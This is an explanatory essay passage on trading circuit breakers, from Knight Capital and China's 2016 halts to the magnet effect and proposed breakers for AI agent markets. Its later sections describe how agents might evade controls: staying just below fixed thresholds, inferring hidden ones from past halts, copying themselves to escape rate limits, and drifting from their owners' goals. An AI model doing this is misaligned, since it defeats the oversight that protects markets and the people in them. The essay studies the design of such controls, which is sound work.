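The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, already covered this kind of failure. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders that exceed a preset capital limit. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Knight's screen did not meet the rule because it showed trades only after they had happened. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first under this rule.

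Since January 2018, EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, size and number of their orders, and to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their unfilled orders. Firms must also count how often a trading strategy repeats. After a set number of repetitions, the software has to disable the trading system until a designated employee turns it back on. This circuit breaker with a manual reset goes further than Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires only that people can stop a system.

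### China's market-wide breaker

A firm's own circuit breaker stops only that firm's trading, while an exchange can halt trading for everyone to interrupt a panic. A market-wide halt would probably not have helped with Knight, which bought about as much as it sold and so affected single stocks more than the market as a whole.

At the start of 2016, China introduced a market-wide breaker based on the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. If the index rose or fell by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if the move reached 7%, the market closed for the day.

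The breaker tripped on its first day in use, Monday 4 January. The index was down 5% at 13:12, and trading in Shanghai stopped until 13:27, according to the Hong Kong exchange (HKEX) in its *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016). The fall then reached 7%, and the market closed early. On Thursday 7 January, the first halt lasted from 09:42 to 09:57, HKEX reported, and the market closed for the day at 09:58. The market was open for 14 minutes that day, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016). That evening the Chinese regulator suspended the breaker.

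The regulator's reason was that the breaker had amplified price swings instead of calming them, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), a bulletin from the Bank of Finland. On 7 January, the index fell 5% in 12 minutes, and after the halt it fell another two points in only a minute or two. Traders may have rushed to sell before a second halt closed the market. Orders to sell may also have built up during the first halt, which would have made prices drop quickly even if nobody feared another.

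The threshold was also low for such a volatile market. BOFIT reports that the breaker would have tripped 20 times in the summer of 2015 alone. Investors had other reasons to sell, such as weak Chinese manufacturing figures, so the breaker did not cause the whole fall.

### The magnet effect

Traders who expect a halt may sell sooner to avoid being stuck with their shares, which pushes prices down and brings the halt nearer. Economists call this the magnet effect. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) describes how a trader on 4 January 2016 might have reasoned that, if the index started to fall, they should sell quickly before trading stopped.

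A simple calculation shows how this can trip a breaker that the news alone would not have tripped. Suppose that for every point the index falls, worried traders sell enough to push it down by another k points. That second fall worries them again, and so on:

total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − k)

If bad news lowers the index by 4% and k is 0.25, the total fall is 4 + 1 + 0.25 + …, or about 5.3%. Without the worried selling, the index would have fallen only 4%, short of China's 5% threshold. The calculation is simplified, since real traders would worry more as the halt came nearer.

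*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a mathematical model of a market with and without a breaker. In the model, the magnet effect appears even if investors do not panic. They cannot adjust their holdings when news arrives during a halt, so owning shares becomes riskier. As a halt comes nearer, they want to hold fewer shares, and the price has to fall until someone is willing to buy. Near the threshold, prices therefore swing more, trading increases, and the chance of a trip rises faster and faster.

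Chen and his co-authors then looked at trading in futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, prices swung more, trading increased and further sharp falls became more likely, much as the model predicts. But prices also swing more on bad days in markets without breakers, so these data alone do not prove that the breaker caused this.

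Other studies disagree. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists 33 studies, of which 21 found the effect and 12 did not. It calls the academic consensus "far from conclusive". Most of the studies concern limits on single stocks or futures, because market-wide halts are very rare. Researchers also cannot observe how a market would have behaved on the same day without the breaker.

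Even the studies of China's 2016 trading halts conflict. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines a few stocks that reached their own daily price ceilings during the collapse. By one measure, the pull towards the ceiling was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of the market-wide threshold. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* also reports that the halts increased volatility. But a 2016 study by Hao, included in Sifat and Mohamad's survey, found no magnet effect.

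The best evidence against the magnet effect is Clapham (2018), *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, which studied 3,271 short interruptions on two European trading venues. Trading slowed as prices approached the threshold, and falling prices recovered slightly.

The length of the halt may explain part of the disagreement. A trader loses little by waiting out a short interruption, but on 4 January 2016 anyone who had not sold before the 7% threshold was reached could not sell until the next day. The magnet effect is also harder to find in futures than in shares, which fits this explanation because a trader who cannot sell one futures contract can often use a similar one instead.

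### US thresholds and the halts of March 2020

The US breaker leaves much more room between the first halt and the close. JD Supra, a legal analysis site, lists the breaker's three thresholds, which are falls in the S&P 500.

| | China, January 2016 | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute halt | 5% | 7%, and again at 13% |
| Closure for the day | 7% | 20% |
| Points between first halt and closure | 2 | 13 |
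| Moves that count | Rises and falls | Falls only |
| Late in the day | | From 3:25 p.m., only a 20% fall stops trading |

The United States chose these numbers partly by trial and error. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the main US index of the time fell by 9.2%, just short of the 10% threshold for a halt. The breaker had worked as designed, but most observers thought a halt would have been better, according to *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), by the US exchange IEX. Regulators then lowered the first threshold to 7%.

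The market hit the new threshold four times at the start of the pandemic, on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* notes that the previous market-wide halt was in October 1997. According to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, prices fell faster as they approached the threshold, which suggests a magnet effect. The center also quotes the New York Stock Exchange as saying that on three of the four days the market stayed near the 7% level for most of the day after the halt. On 16 March it stayed near that level at first but later fell almost twice as far.

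Researchers disagree on whether these halts helped. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that investors bought more of the worst-hit stocks, and concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market. WFE, the trade association of the world's exchanges, also concluded that they helped, though its members run the breakers. Chen told Vereckey that he saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the market approached the thresholds, and that it would probably have been fine without the halts, which would make all four false trips.

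Chen recommends setting the threshold according to how much a market normally moves, so a volatile market like China's needs a higher threshold than the US market. He also advises against using price alone, because a large fall may be a sensible response to bad news. A breaker could also check for signs that trading itself has broken down. At Knight, for example, it could have counted how many trades the software made for each customer order.

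The US and Chinese experiences fit the idea that a wide gap between thresholds weakens the magnet effect. After a 7% fall in the United States, the next halt is another six percentage points away, so traders have less reason to hurry. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gap, because individual investors dominate Chinese trading and may react differently from the large institutions that are more important in the United States.

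### What the Bank of England is studying

The Bank of England is considering whether markets need a similar stop for AI agents. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the idea in *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in Portugal on 30 June. She said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

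Breeden's main concern about trading agents is that they could respond to the same event in the same way. This might happen because several firms use the same supplier's model, or because different models have learned from similar data. If many agents sell at once, they make a fall in prices worse. Breeden adds that an agent's goals could drift away from those its owner gave it.

She also doubts that firms could have a person check everything an agent does. Knight's software made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. If a person needed five seconds to approve each one, Knight would have needed more than 7,000 people, and most of them would have had little idea whether a given trade made sense. People can still set limits, investigate why a circuit breaker tripped and decide when trading resumes.

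The Bank is working with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, on simulated markets in which language models trade with one another. The aim is to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden says this work can also explore three possible remedies:

- making markets resilient enough to cope with agents;
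- building public goals, such as financial stability, into what agents try to achieve;
- adding guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

The market-wide stop is a research question, and the Bank has not decided to introduce one. Headlines such as Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* can make it sound further along than it is. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, describes the speech as a change after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were sufficient. In January, a committee of British MPs had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Breeden (2026) rejected that accusation in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

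Breeden does not specify in the speech what such a breaker would measure. A fall in prices does not show whether AI agents caused it. To stop only the agents, exchanges would need to know which orders come from them. Stopping them could also make the fall worse if they were doing much of the buying. Halting all trading avoids both problems, but it also blocks sales by a pension fund that needs the money to pay its members.

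### Breakers for networks of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply the idea to agents in general. They expect that many specialised agents working together could become far more capable than any one of them, possibly before anyone notices. They propose keeping such agents in a controlled market, separate from the open internet, where agents buy services from one another under fixed rules.

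Circuit breakers are one of these rules. They would track, for example, how quickly deals between agents are increasing, whether one group is taking most of the computing power, and how fast agents are creating new tools. The response would become stronger in steps:

1. Raise the cost of each deal, or limit the rate of deals, for the fastest agents or in one part of the market.
2. If that is not enough, pause all non-essential activity in the whole market.

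After a pause, activity would resume fully only once the problem had been analyzed, identified and, if necessary, contained. This is stricter than the fixed 15 minutes of a stock market halt, but a pause triggered by a false alarm would last as long as the analysis. The designers would have to define "non-essential" so that agents can still reach a safe state before they stop.

Tomašev and colleagues do not test this design in an experiment or simulation, or suggest numbers for the thresholds. They acknowledge that many of their proposed measures still need to be developed. Stock markets provide some evidence that halts can work, but none about the milder first step proposed for AI agents.

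The researchers also expect advanced agents to learn a fixed threshold and stay just below it, for instance by spreading out a burst of deals. They therefore recommend changing the thresholds and keeping them hidden from agents.

### Whether agents would rush to beat a halt

The magnet effect can occur only when participants know that a stop is near, would lose something if it happened, and can avoid the loss by acting first. Their actions must also move the measured quantity towards the threshold. The breaker around the insurer's language model does not meet these conditions, because the model gains nothing by failing sooner, but agents that trade with one another could meet all of them.

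Suppose 1,000 agents each make 10 deals a minute, and the breaker pauses the whole market at 12,000 deals a minute. If the agents expect a pause, each may hurry to finish its work and make 13 deals a minute. Together they make 13,000, which trips the breaker. An agent that holds back lowers the total by only three deals, so the breaker still trips and the agent is caught in the pause with its work unfinished.

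If each agent instead has its own limit of 12 deals a minute, it has good reason to stay below it, because only its own restraint keeps it from being stopped. Tomašev and colleagues expect this behaviour. Agents may therefore rush towards a shared threshold but approach an individual one slowly, and a breaker for a network has to handle both.

Agents built on the same model could make the rush stronger, because they may all decide to sell at once, leaving few buyers. In the earlier formula, if k rose from 0.25 to 0.6, news that lowered prices by only 2% would be enough to reach a 5% threshold. These values are invented, and nobody yet knows what k would be for AI agents.

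The step-by-step design could weaken the effect. If a higher fee costs an agent $2 and a full pause costs it $100 in unfinished deals, the agent has little reason to rush before the fee but a strong reason to rush before the pause. Rate limits help more, because an agent that may make only ten deals a minute cannot rush. But it could start copies of itself, so the limit must also apply to the agent's owner. Tomašev and colleagues propose registered identities that link every agent to a legal owner, which would make this possible.

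Hiding the threshold might also help, since agents cannot rush to act before a limit is reached if they do not know where it is. But they could estimate it from past halts. Clapham found no magnet effect with either public or secret limits, so his results do not show whether secrecy would help.

Simulated markets like those in the Bank of England's project could provide the comparison that real markets lack. Researchers could give the same agents the same bad news three times: with no breaker, with a public 5% threshold and with a secret one. If agents sell more when prices have fallen between 4% and 5%, but only when the threshold is public, the magnet effect also occurs among AI agents. Dong, Chen and colleagues have already reproduced the effect in a simulated stock market (*The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*), but they programmed their traders' behaviour. Language models would have to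 work out for themselves that it pays to sell first.
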